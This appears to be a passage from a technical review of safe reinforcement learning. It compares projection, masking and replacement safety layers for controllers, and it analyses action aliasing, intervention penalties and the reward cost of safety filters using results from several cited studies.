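Raising the proposed u2 by 0.01 raises the executed u2 by 0.01, but a small change in the proposed u1 doesn't change the executed action. The reward gradient along u1 is therefore zero. If the best action were (0.2, 0.5), which is inside the safe set, an algorithm that follows the reward gradient would not move towards it from (1.0, 0.5).

Projection always removes the gradient perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. With the constraint u1 + u2 ≤ 1, the proposals (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.8) both become (0.5, 0.5), and only changes along the edge affect the projected action. At a corner, the learner can lose the gradient in every direction. If u2 ≤ 0.4 also applies, both proposals become (0.6, 0.4) and the Jacobian is zero.

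An intervention penalty restores the signal. With weight 1, a squared-distance penalty on (1.0, 0.5) is (1.0 - 0.4)² = 0.36. Its slope along u1 is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the agent gains by lowering u1. The slope shrinks as the proposal approaches the edge of the safe set, falling to 0.2 at u1 = 0.5, where the penalty is 0.01. A penalty equal to the plain distance would keep a slope of 1 up to the edge. Inside the safe set both penalties are zero, and the learner follows the task reward alone.

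### Projecting in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) compare two ways to train an agent whose unsafe actions are projected onto the safe set. Both use actor-critic algorithms, which train two neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates future reward. Training adjusts the actor in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

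In safe environment reinforcement learning (SE-RL), the projection is part of the environment, and the critic evaluates the agent's proposed actions, as with the naive tuple. In safe policy reinforcement learning (SP-RL), the projection is the last layer of the policy. The critic evaluates the executed actions, and training differentiates through the projection to compute how the proposed action should change.

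The projection can count as part of the policy or as part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal values. In both, the agent proposes an action, the projection turns it into the executed action, and the machine moves to its next state. Any safe policy is also available in the environment version, as it was under replacement in the theorem of Hunt and colleagues. But algorithms rarely find the optimum when states and actions are continuous, so equal optimal values do not determine which version trains better.

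For one family of algorithms, the two versions are identical in practice too. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) samples its actions from the policy, and its critic's value estimate depends only on the state. Sébastien Gros and colleagues showed earlier that the policy version can use the probability of the originally proposed action in its update, as the environment version does. Both versions then have the same states, rewards and probabilities, so if they start from the same network weights, they make the same updates at every step.

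The versions differ for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in a given state. Twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) trains such a policy with a critic that estimates the value of a state and action together. In the environment version, all proposals that project onto the same action have the same true value, so an accurate critic's estimate doesn't change as an unsafe proposal moves perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.

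In the policy version, the critic can have a useful gradient at the executed action, but training multiplies it by the projection's Jacobian. Suppose the gradient at (0.4, 0.5) is (-3, 2), which means that the agent should lower u1 and raise u2. The Jacobian there is diag(0, 1), which is rank-deficient, so the product is (0, 2) and the signal to lower u1 is lost.

A perfect critic is flat, but a trained critic's errors may leave some slope for the actor to follow. The zero in the Jacobian is exact and affects every update from an unsafe proposal, so Markgraf and colleagues expected aliasing to do more harm in the policy version.

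They illustrated both effects by training a critic for a single quadrotor state and updating a deterministic policy 50 times. Without a safety layer, the policy reached the best safe action. With projection in the environment, it stopped outside the safe set, and projecting its final proposed action did not give the best safe action. With projection in the policy, it made no progress perpendicular to the edge of the safe set.

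### Remedies

In the environment version, the usual remedy is to subtract w‖a - ã‖² from the reward, where w is a weight. The critic estimates the sum of future rewards, so its estimate also includes penalties that an action will cause later. This can move proposed actions into the interior of the safe set.

The same reward penalty fails in the policy version because the deficient Jacobian still multiplies the critic's gradient. Earlier work instead adds the squared distance to the actor's training loss, which Markgraf and colleagues call a per-sample loss. This loss considers only the current step, and it can move a proposed action to the edge of the safe set but no further. It also gives the agent a different objective from the penalised environment version, so the theorem on equal optimal values no longer applies.

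Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the sum of future penalties as a function of the proposed action. The actor follows the gradients of both critics. The penalty critic's gradient does not pass through the projection, so zeros in the projection's Jacobian do not cancel it. The penalty critic also restores the correspondence with the penalised environment version.

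### Results on four tasks

The experiments used four tasks. Two involved balancing a pendulum and a quadrotor with six state variables and two thrusts. Robust control invariant sets defined the safe actions for both. In a navigation task, a point mass had to reach a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which always blocked the way. In an energy task, the agent controlled a building's battery and heat pump, trading off electricity cost against indoor temperature. Each design had seven training runs, evaluated on ten random seeds, and each remedy was tested with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

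The table gives the average test returns with TD3, using the best weight for each remedy. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Task | Environment, plain | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, plain | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -11.5 | -13.2 | -10.5 | -8.1 | -7.5 |
| Quadrotor | -49.4 | -42.8 | -66.3 | -49.3 | -44.3 |
| Navigation | -34.2 | -32.7 | -51.3 | -26.1 | -31.0 |
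| Energy | -16.1 | -18.7 | -26.5 | -13.6 | -12.6 |

Without remedies, the policy version was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, as the theory predicts, and some of its training runs did not converge. With remedies, it improved on all four. According to the paper's statistical tests, at least one improved policy version always matched or beat the penalised environment version, but the improved version took roughly 4 to 12 times as long to train.

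These comparisons somewhat favour the remedies, because each remedy was reported at the best of four weights, chosen by the final test result, while the plain versions had no such choice. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 for returns of about -30 on the navigation task. The gap on that task between the plain policy version and everything else is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between the two policy remedies on the pendulum is too small to rank them reliably.

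The best remedy depends on whether the best safe action lies inside the safe set or on its edge. In the balancing task, the machine is safest near its resting point, where the reward is also highest, so the penalty critic is a good fit because it can move proposals into the interior. In the navigation task, the shortest route passes close to the obstacles, so the best safe action is usually on the edge, and the per-sample loss stops moving proposals once they reach it.

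Penalties can also lower the return. On the pendulum, the plain environment version hardly ever triggered the layer, so the penalty had almost nothing to correct, and the return fell to -45.5 at weight 2. On the energy task, weights of 1 and 2 removed all interventions, but the return fell from -16.1 to -23.1 and -20.9, respectively. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 while the return rose.

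The two plain versions of A2C scored identically on every task, confirming that they are equivalent. Remedies made a large difference on the pendulum, where the plain agents scored -177.1. A reward penalty raised this to -24.6 at weight 0.5, but only to -156.4 at weight 2. The per-sample loss, applied to the mean of the random policy, scored between -7.1 and -8.0 at all four weights. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that penalty-based remedies usually beat the per-sample loss for A2C. This is true on the quadrotor (-50.3 against -58.6), but the pendulum is a large exception. On the navigation task, the plain agent scored -19.5, which was better than the score with any remedy.

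The published A2C figures for the energy task are unreliable. The per-sample column repeats the TD3 figures exactly, which looks like a copying error. The columns for the reward penalty and the penalty critic differ, although the two methods should be equivalent for A2C. The theory doesn't cover PPO or soft actor-critic (SAC), two widely used algorithms with stochastic policies, so the equivalence may not hold for them.

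### Thirteen algorithms under action constraints

The earlier and broader *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots: a two-joint arm, a hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". Twelve settings added constraints, such as a limit on the joints' mechanical power, and one had none. Each algorithm ran with ten random seeds per setting, for 300,000 steps on the arm and a million on the other robots.

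The constraints were formulas supplied in advance, with no verifier or disturbances. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents learn when a layer restricts their actions, but gives no evidence about whether the robots stay safe.

Nine of the algorithms extended TD3 and four extended SAC. Apart from differentiable projection layers, they differed mainly in what the critic learned from and how the layer mapped a forbidden action to a permitted one. A critic can learn from the executed action (the safe action tuple) or the proposed action (the naive tuple). Some variants added a penalty for the size of the constraint violation.

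Neural Frank-Wolfe policy optimisation uses the critic's gradient to pick a permitted target action, then trains the policy towards it, which avoids the projection's Jacobian. α-projection moves a forbidden action in a straight line towards a central point of the permitted set until it reaches the edge. With a centre at (-0.3, 0) and the constraint u1 ≤ 0.4, the proposal (1.0, 0.5) becomes (0.4, 0.27) and (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0.4, 0.35). The learner therefore gets some signal along u1, although forbidden proposals on the same line from the centre still map to the same action. Radial squashing pulls every action smoothly towards the centre, including permitted ones, and keeps a signal in all directions.

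Counting how often each algorithm had one of the three highest average rewards in the 12 constrained settings gives this ranking:

| Algorithm | Top-three places |
|---|---|
| SAC, critic trained on proposals, with penalty | 9 |
| Neural Frank-Wolfe (TD3) | 6 |
| TD3, critic trained on proposals, with penalty | 5 |
| SAC, critic trained on proposals | 4 |
| SAC with radial squashing | 4 |
| SAC with α-projection | 3 |
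| TD3, critic trained on executed actions, with penalty | 2 |
| TD3, critic trained on proposals | 1 |
| TD3 with α-projection | 1 |
| TD3 with radial squashing | 1 |
| TD3, critic trained on executed actions | 0 |
| TD3 with a differentiable projection layer, with or without penalty | 0 |

The simplest approach did well. It treats the projection as part of the environment and records the proposed action, and its best form adds a penalty. Kasaura and colleagues recommend its SAC variants as a first choice, partly because they are easy to implement. However, with the strictest power limit on the arm, the penalty lowered SAC's average reward from 18.8 to 15.8.

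The ranking does not show how far apart the scores were. On the arm, many algorithms scored between 17 and 19 with standard errors around 0.3, so places there mean little. Neural Frank-Wolfe earned five of its six places on the arm, but on the half-cheetah with a power limit it scored 6,213 against 9,973 for the best algorithm. The differentiable layers ran in only five of the 12 settings, because the software could not express one of the arm's constraints and the layers were too slow for the larger robots with normal training batches.

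Training the critic on executed actions was the clearest failure. On the walker with two combined constraints, it scored 856, compared with 3,959 for a critic trained on proposed actions. This is probably because the actor's update uses the critic's slope at the original proposal, but the critic was trained only on permitted actions, so its estimates for forbidden proposals are extrapolated. With TD3, the safe action tuple therefore works poorly if the actor's update ignores the projection.

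Kasaura and colleagues found no significant advantage for differentiable layers, whereas Markgraf and colleagues found that improved policy versions match or beat penalised environment versions. The results are closer than these conclusions suggest. Kasaura and colleagues compared a penalised layer with the penalised environment version in eight settings, five on the arm and three with training batches kept small to include the differentiable layers. The layer had the higher average in four of the eight. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights and added the penalty critic, while Kasaura and colleagues describe one penalty formula and no search over weights. These differences in tuning could account for much of the disagreement.

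## Masking unsafe actions before the agent chooses

Masking computes the permitted actions before the agent chooses, so the agent can choose only among them. Replacement and projection correct the agent's choice afterward, so it learns from an action it did not choose or from a gradient flattened by the correction.

### Finite lists of actions

A policy for a finite list of actions usually works in two steps. A neural network outputs one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing by the sum. Krasowski and colleagues write the masked policy as

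π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / (sum of π(b | s) over all verified actions b)

Suppose a car can brake, hold its speed, accelerate or change lanes, and the policy gives these actions probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Traffic ahead and alongside makes accelerating and changing lanes unsafe. The two remaining actions have a total probability of 0.4, so the masked policy brakes with probability 0.25 and holds its speed with probability 0.75. Programs usually do this by setting the forbidden logits to a large negative number before the softmax.

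Uniform replacement would instead split the forbidden 0.6 evenly between braking and holding, so the car would brake with probability 0.4 and hold with probability 0.6. The mask keeps the policy's original 3:1 ratio of holding to braking. With a fixed policy, GiveSafe would give the same probabilities as the mask, 0.25 for braking and 0.75 for holding, but a masked agent also uses them when it learns.

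To see why this matters, suppose the car holds its speed. A policy gradient algorithm computes how the logarithm of that action's probability changes with each logit, then scales the result by how well the action turned out. In the order brake, hold, accelerate, change lane, the derivatives are

without the mask: (-0.1, 0.7, -0.4, -0.2)

with the mask: (-0.25, 0.25, 0, 0)

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that the gradient computed from the masked probabilities is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy meets the condition of the policy gradient theorem.

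"A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms" tests masking with PPO on µRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which the agent had to collect resources. A randomly chosen unit is one the agent can command 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.35% on the largest. One group of agents lost reward for each invalid action, with four sizes of penalty including zero. A second group used the mask, and a third, "naive" group sampled actions from the masked policy but learned from the gradient of the unmasked one. The agents trained with the mask were also tested without it. The table gives average returns at the end of training over four runs, using the best of the four penalties for the first group.

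| Map | Penalty | Mask | Naive mask | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. The naive mask scored well, but its policy changed much more between updates. On the largest map, it took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for the proper mask.

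An invalid action in µRTS only wastes a turn, and the rules of the game give the exact set of valid ones. The experiment therefore shows that masking helps exploration when most actions are useless. It doesn't compare masking with replacement or projection. The last column does matter for safety, because it shows that when the mask was removed after training, the agents picked an invalid unit between 64 and 165 times per episode of at most 200 steps. This happens because the masked gradient is zero for forbidden actions, so the agent gets no direct training on an action in the states where the mask forbids it. Like a replacement shield, a safety mask therefore has to stay in place after training.

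### The Q-learning target

Q-learning algorithms such as the deep Q-network (DQN) estimate Q(s, a), the future reward after taking action a in state s. With a mask, the agent explores by drawing uniformly from the verified actions and otherwise takes the verified action with the highest estimate. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the learning target has to change too:

target = r + γ × (largest Q(s', b) over the verified actions b in s')

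where r is the reward, s' is the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose the estimates in s' are 2 for braking, 5 for holding, 9 for accelerating and 4 for changing lane, with r = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the verifier forbids accelerating and changing lane, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. An ordinary target would use the 9 and come to 9.1. The agent never accelerates in that state, so no experience would correct the 9, and the error would spread to the states that lead there.

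### Rescaling a box

Continuous actions can't be masked one by one. The linear rescaling of Krasowski and colleagues instead shrinks the full action range onto the verified set, which requires both to be boxes with sides parallel to the axes and the same centre. On the rail, the two centres coincide only at x = 0. At x = 0.3, the verified set is [-0.7, 0.1], and the widest interval inside it centred on 0 is [-0.1, 0.1], a quarter of the verified set's width. At x = 0.5, no such interval exists.

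The requirement of a common centre is easy to drop, since the formula also works for an off-centre interval. The requirement of a box is more serious. Take a drone with two rotors that flies in a vertical plane. The sum of the thrusts lifts it and the difference tilts it. Measured from hovering, let each thrust lie between -1 and 1, and suppose the verifier accepts

|u1 - u2| ≤ 0.2 and |u1 + u2| ≤ 1.6

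This is a narrow strip of area 0.64 along the diagonal. The largest box inside it is a square with sides of 0.2 and area 0.04, so a box mask would forbid fifteen sixteenths of the verified actions. Stolz and colleagues had this problem with their two-rotor drone, where the search for a verified box often had no solution. Krasowski and colleagues also got mixed results with the box mask on their quadrotor.

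### Ray, generator and distributional masks

Stolz and colleagues replace the box with a zonotope, the set of all points

c + Gβ, with every entry of β between -1 and 1

where c is the centre and the columns of G are called generators. The strip above is a zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (0.8, 0.8) and (0.1, -0.1). On the safety tasks, their method fixes the directions of the generators in advance. At each step a solver then chooses the centre and the generator lengths to make the zonotope as large as possible, while every state that its actions can lead to stays safe. It measures size by the geometric mean of the lengths, because the exact volume is expensive to compute.

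The **ray mask** pulls each proposal a towards the centre:

executed action = c + (λ_r / λ_A)(a - c)

Here λ_r and λ_A are the distances from c to the edge of the verified set and to the edge of the full range, both in the direction of a. For the proposal (0.6, -0.2), the ray leaves the full range at (1, -0.33) and the strip at (0.15, -0.05). The ratio λ_r/λ_A is therefore 0.15, and the executed action is (0.09, -0.03). Projection would give (0.3, 0.1). The ray mask also moves safe proposals, for example from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.4).

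The ray mask is one-to-one, like the linear rescaling, so it avoids action aliasing. The probability density of an executed action equals the density of its proposal times a factor that does not depend on the policy's parameters. This factor drops out when PPO differentiates the log density, so the update is the same whether the ray mask is part of the policy or the environment.

The ray mask weakens the gradient along the ray without removing it. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* works this out for two balls with the same centre, where the gradient shrinks by the ratio of their radii. The paper also proposes a hyperbolic version that disturbs safe actions less. With λ_a as the distance from the centre to the proposal, the executed action lies at a distance of

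λ_r × tanh(λ_a / λ_r) / tanh(λ_A / λ_r)

from the centre. On the rail at x = 0, this turns a proposal of 0.3 into 0.26, whereas the linear mask gives 0.12. A proposal of 0.8 becomes 0.39 instead of 0.32. However, the derivative at 0.8 falls from 0.4 to about 0.07, so the learner gets a much weaker signal from unsafe proposals.

The **generator mask** lets the agent choose β instead of the action. On the strip, β = (0.5, 1) gives the action (0.5, 0.3). If the policy draws β from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the executed action is also normal, with mean c + Gμ and covariance GΣGᵀ. A normal distribution is unbounded, so the program has to clip β to the range from -1 to 1 for the safety proof to hold.

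The number of generators has to be the same in every state because it fixes the size of the network's output. If it equals the number of action dimensions and G is invertible, the policy gradient keeps its usual form. With more generators, several values of β can give the same action. For generators (1, 1), (1, -1) and (1, 0), both β = (0, 0, 0) and β = (0.5, 0.5, -1) give the centre. Stolz and colleagues therefore derive the gradient from the density of the executed action a_r:

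gradient with respect to μ = Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(a_r - c - Gμ)

The **distributional mask** is the continuous counterpart of the masked softmax. It sets the policy's density to zero outside the verified set and divides the rest by its integral over the set. No formula exists for sampling from this distribution in several dimensions, so the method uses a random walk. From the current point, it picks a random direction and draws a new point from the policy's density along the part of that line inside the set. It repeats this N³ times for N action dimensions, which is 8 times for two dimensions and 216 for six.

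The gradient for the distributional mask should include the derivative of its normalizing integral, but this is intractable for zonotopes, so Stolz and colleagues leave it out. The distributional mask therefore learns the same way as the naive mask in µRTS. On the rail at x = 0, take the Gaussian policy with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, cut off to [-0.4, 0.4], and suppose the agent executes 0.3 and does better than expected. The correct update raises the mean because 0.3 is above the cut-off policy's average of 0.09, but the simplified update lowers it because 0.3 is below the Gaussian's mean of 0.5.

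Such errors cancel on average if the algorithm scores every action exactly relative to the masked policy's average, because the missing term is the same for all actions in a state. PPO estimates these scores and reuses each batch for several updates, so the errors don't fully cancel. Stolz and colleagues suggest that the simplification may explain why this mask converged slightly worse.

### Results on four tasks

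Stolz and colleagues trained PPO on four tasks with each mask, with uniform replacement, and with no safety layer. They ran each combination with ten random seeds and searched 50 hyperparameter settings for each mask on each task. In the first task, Seeker, a point has to reach a goal behind a round obstacle. The second and third are balancing tasks, one with the two-rotor drone and the other with a drone that has twelve state variables and four inputs. The fourth uses a two-legged walker with six joints and a fixed limit on total power. This limit constrains actions directly and is not derived from a set of safe states.

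The table shows the average return of the trained agents, together with the share of the action range that the mask permits.

| Task | Permitted share | No layer | Replacement | Ray | Generator | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 70% | -71.0 | -60.2 | -20.5 | 18.6 | -13.7 |
| Two-rotor drone | 28% | -0.80 | -0.25 | -0.26 | -0.25 | -0.23 |
| Four-input drone | 25% | -1.00 | -0.68 | -0.63 | -0.68 | -0.66 |
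| Walker | about 8% | 1.2 | 234.9 | 1,941.8 | 1,443.6 | not run |

Masking and replacement score about the same on both drones, with differences about as large as the standard deviations (0.02 to 0.09). The published reward formula for the drones can only give positive values, so these negative scores must use a different scale, but scores within each row can still be compared.

On Seeker, all three masks beat replacement, although part of the gap may come from the experimental setup. The replacement agent often reached the goal during training, when its actions were random, but in deployment it used a deterministic policy and failed in all ten runs that the paper plots. Its hyperparameter search also selected a learning rate about 430 times smaller than the ray mask's, which suggests that the search did not find a good setting.

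The gap is largest on the walker. More than 92% of random actions break its power limit, so under replacement an untrained agent mostly executes uniformly random actions unrelated to its proposals. The score without a safety layer is of little use here because the episode ends at the first violation, so PPO trained with no power limit is a better comparison. It scored 2,177.6, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05% of its actions stayed within the limit. The standard deviations on the walker are about 1,000 for the ray mask and 700 for the generator mask, so it is uncertain which mask scores higher.

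Stolz and colleagues conclude from the first three tasks that masking seems to beat replacement when the share of permitted actions is not too small. The walker does not fit this pattern, since it has the smallest share and the clearest advantage for masking. It may matter more that the best actions in balancing tasks are near the middle of the permitted set, where any layer that pulls actions inwards does well.

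### How much of the verified set a mask needs

Failsafe replacement needs only one safe substitute action. If a mask allowed only that action, the agent would choose it with probability 1 whatever its network computed, so the gradient would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a function that efficiently finds a large enough set of verified actions in each state, ideally all the safe ones. With a list of 1,000 actions, the mask must classify all 1,000 as safe or unsafe at every step.

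*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that offers both masking and replacement. The mask compares the risk of every action in the current state with a threshold. Masking works only with learning algorithms that accept a mask. Replacement checks only the proposed action and, if it is too risky, substitutes one that the user supplies, such as braking. The library computes all the risks before training, which is possible because its models have finitely many states and actions. If no action meets the threshold, the mask permits the least risky ones, so the agent can still act, but its action exceeds the threshold.

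When actions are continuous, the mask cannot check every candidate, so it needs an explicit description of the set of safe actions. This description must be an inner approximation, lying entirely inside the verified set, because no later check catches an unsafe action. If the approximation is too small, the agent permanently loses access to some good actions. More generators can describe the set more closely, but they also increase the number of values to be learned with the generator mask. In preliminary runs on the walker, the generator mask outperformed the ray mask with 12 generators but fell behind with 36, the number used in the final experiment.

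The ray mask needs only a centre and the distance to the edge along one ray. When the verifier supplies only a safe state set, *Leveraging Analytic Gradients* describes how to estimate the centre with little computation, by projecting the unsafe proposal onto the edge of the verified set, continuing in the same direction to the far side and taking the midpoint. The ray has to stay inside the set, so the mask cannot cover a set with separate parts. A continuous mask therefore has to give up one of the two routes round an obstacle, as projection layers usually do. A mask over a finite list of actions can keep both routes, as can failsafe replacement.

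### Two comparisons in driving

Krasowski and colleagues describe two driving studies that compare masking with projection. In one, Mathis Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) studied adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, and found that masking converged slightly faster. This suggests that masking need not slow learning on such tasks. However, a cruise controller essentially has one input, acceleration, so the result doesn't show how well masking works with coupled inputs such as the drone's two thrusts. It also doesn't show which agent drives better in the end.

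Wang (2022) compared trained agents and found that the masked one reached its goal less often than the projected one. However, the masked agent had only three actions to choose from, while the projected agent could use a continuous range. Suppose the three actions are accelerations of -5, 0 and 3 m/s², and the verifier currently allows up to 2.5 m/s². The mask leaves -5 and 0, so the car cannot speed up, whereas projection turns a proposal of 3 into 2.5. An agent with the same three actions and no mask would also drive coarsely, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the mask from the effect of having only three actions. Separating them would require testing a continuous mask or an unmasked agent with the same three actions.

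## What the layer costs in reward

A safety layer can lower an agent's reward in three ways. The verified set may leave out safe actions that the best policy would use. The layer may distort the learning signal and keep the agent from learning the best policy the layer allows. The agent may also learn to rely on the layer, which doesn't lower reward while the layer is in place but can lower it greatly after the layer is removed.

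All three can happen on the rail. Suppose the reward at each step is the position to which the agent sends the cart, x + a. The wind never exceeds 0.05, but the verifier assumes it can reach 0.1. The best safe policy always sends the cart to 0.45, but the verifier rejects any move past 0.4, so even a perfect learner loses 0.05 per step. An agent that learns to send the cart only to 0.3 loses another 0.1, which a better algorithm could recover. If the agent instead always proposes a = 1, a projection layer changes the action so that the cart moves to 0.4, the best verified result. Without the layer, the cart would leave the rail.

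In symbols, let V_safe be the return of the best truly safe policy, V_ver the return of the best policy that uses only verified actions, and V_on the return of the trained agent with the layer on. Then

V_safe - V_on = (V_safe - V_ver) + (V_ver - V_on)

The first bracket is the reward lost because the verifier is cautious, and the second is the reward lost because learning is imperfect. Reliance is a separate quantity, V_on - V_off, where V_off is the same agent's return without the layer. It can be negative, because the agent may earn more reward without the layer by breaking the safety limits. Most experiments report only V_on and V_off, since finding the other two values would require solving the task exactly.

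Action aliasing belongs in the second bracket, and its usual remedy is the intervention penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Via Projection On A Safe Set* (Gros et al., 2020) found that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, but that a simple change to the method solves the problem.

### A theorem about the long run

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a sufficiently permissive safety filter, as control engineers often call the layer, does not lower the best return an agent can reach in the long run. Many researchers assume that such a filter must reduce reward.

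Their task is a Markov decision process with a set of failure states that the system must avoid with probability one. Let Ω* be the largest control invariant set that contains no failure state. An action is safe in a state if every possible next state lies in Ω*. A perfect filter φ meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

φ(s, a) is a safe action for every proposal a

φ(s, a) = a for every safe action a

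The filter therefore never lets an unsafe action through and never changes a safe one. The proof rests on four premises.

The first is mostly technical (the states, actions and probabilities must be mathematically well behaved), but it also requires that Ω* is not empty. For example, if the wind on the rail followed a normal distribution, a gust of any size would be possible, so no action could keep the cart on the rail with certainty and Ω* would be empty.

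The second premise is that every training episode starts inside Ω*. Every policy has some chance of failure from any state outside it, so no filter could rule failure out.

The third premise is that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time and that the rewards are bounded. If a robot's brakes wear out during training, this premise fails unless the state includes the wear.

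The last premise is that a perfect filter exists and that it, too, stays the same over time. This rules out filters that update their model of the system while the agent learns.

Training is safe whatever the agent proposes, by the same induction as for any verified layer. The learning algorithm still converges, as in the theorem of Hunt and colleagues, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, hold behind the filter. This is because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process with fixed rules and bounded rewards. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so it covers agents that learn from the naive tuple.

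The third result concerns the best return. The value V(s) of the best safe policy satisfies

V(s) = largest value of r(s, a) + γ E[V(s')] over all safe actions a

and the value of the best policy behind the filter satisfies

V(s) = largest value of r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s')] over all proposals a

where s' in the second line follows from the filtered action. The expression in the second line depends on the proposal only through φ(s, a). As a runs through all proposals, φ(s, a) runs through all the safe actions and no others, so both lines search the same set. On the rail at x = 0, with a correct wind limit of 0.1, one search covers [-0.4, 0.4] directly and the other covers [-1, 1] after clipping to [-0.4, 0.4]. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, and the two solutions are equal in every state.

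A policy's return in the filtered process also equals the return its filtered actions earn in the real process. If training gets within ε of the best return in the filtered process, the agent and filter together get within ε of the best safe policy's return.

This argument holds however the filter picks a substitute, so it applies to both projection and a failsafe controller. The second condition on φ is also stronger than necessary. A rescaling mask changes safe proposals, but if it can still produce every safe action, the two searches cover the same set.

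Hunt and colleagues had proved a similar result for finite sets of actions with uniform replacement. Oh and colleagues call their result the first because earlier work did not tie the filter to the largest safe set. That connection is a real addition, though it is more a new premise about the filter than new mathematics.

### What "sufficiently permissive" demands

The theorem requires a perfect filter, one that rejects an action only if that action could take the system out of Ω*. There is no bound on the loss from a nearly perfect filter. According to Oh and colleagues, computing Ω* by dynamic programming does not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, so the theorem's premise fails for most robots.

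The theorem is therefore compatible with the losses that other studies have measured. A conservative filter behaves like a perfect filter for a smaller set of actions, so the same proof shows that the agent can reach V_ver in the long run, but not that V_ver equals V_safe. On the rail, with the overcautious wind limit and γ = 0.99, the best policy behind the filter earns 0.4 / 0.01 = 40, and the best safe policy earns 45. No learning algorithm can close that gap, but a more accurate wind limit would.

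The size of the gap depends on the task. If the agent were rewarded for staying near the centre of the rail, the same conservative filter would not reduce its reward, because the best action would always lie well inside the verified set.

The theorem also doesn't cover learning speed, so it holds even if an agent needs ten times as many steps to learn with the filter. The same is true if the agent relies on the filter completely, since the filter has to stay in place after training. For example, the agent that always proposes a = 1 on the rail is optimal in the sense of the theorem.

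### Experiments with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, using a car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed point while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall.

The car's observations contain 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, too many to compute Ω* exactly. The researchers therefore trained one neural network as a fallback policy and another to estimate how safe each state is. One filter overrides the agent when this estimate is too low. The other simulates the agent's action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the simulated car nearly stops without a failure.

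The agents trained with SAC for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, using five random seeds. No violations occurred with the simulating filter in either task. The filter based on the safety estimate let some violations through, but fewer than occurred with constrained policy optimization or with unfiltered SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation. The returns were published only as curves, without a table. On Goal, both filtered agents matched unfiltered SAC. On Circle, the agent with the simulating filter learned faster than the others and finished with a clearly higher return.

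These results show that a filter need not lower the return, but they do not test the theorem, because neither filter is perfect. The theorem also cannot explain a higher return than unfiltered SAC, since an unfiltered agent could find the same safe policy. The gain on Circle must come from easier learning. During exploration, fast driving often ends the episode at the wall, and the filter keeps those episodes going.

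Both tasks also penalize a conservative filter fairly little, because the circle lies inside the wall and the direct route to the goal is often clear. Training the fallback driver took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as training the agent, and the violation counts cover only the agent's training. However, one filter can serve any number of tasks as long as the car and the failure states stay the same.

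### Training a drone behind its filter

An agent trained without its safety filter learns a slightly different task from the one it has to perform once the filter is added. It may keep pushing against a limit and being stopped, which makes the machine jerk back and forth, a behavior control engineers call chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured what an agent gains by training with the filter it will use later.

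Their simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with limits on position, speed and tilt. Its predictive safety filter planned 20 steps ahead. The researchers tested three changes to the training of a PPO agent, separately and in every combination. They filtered its actions during training, deducted a penalty from its reward proportional to the squared size of each correction, and started episodes only in states where the filter could find a safe plan. All three together gave the best return and the fewest violations during training.

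The table compares agents trained with all three changes to agents trained with none of them. Some agents in the second group lost reward for breaking a limit. The return excludes all penalties and cannot exceed 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
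| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

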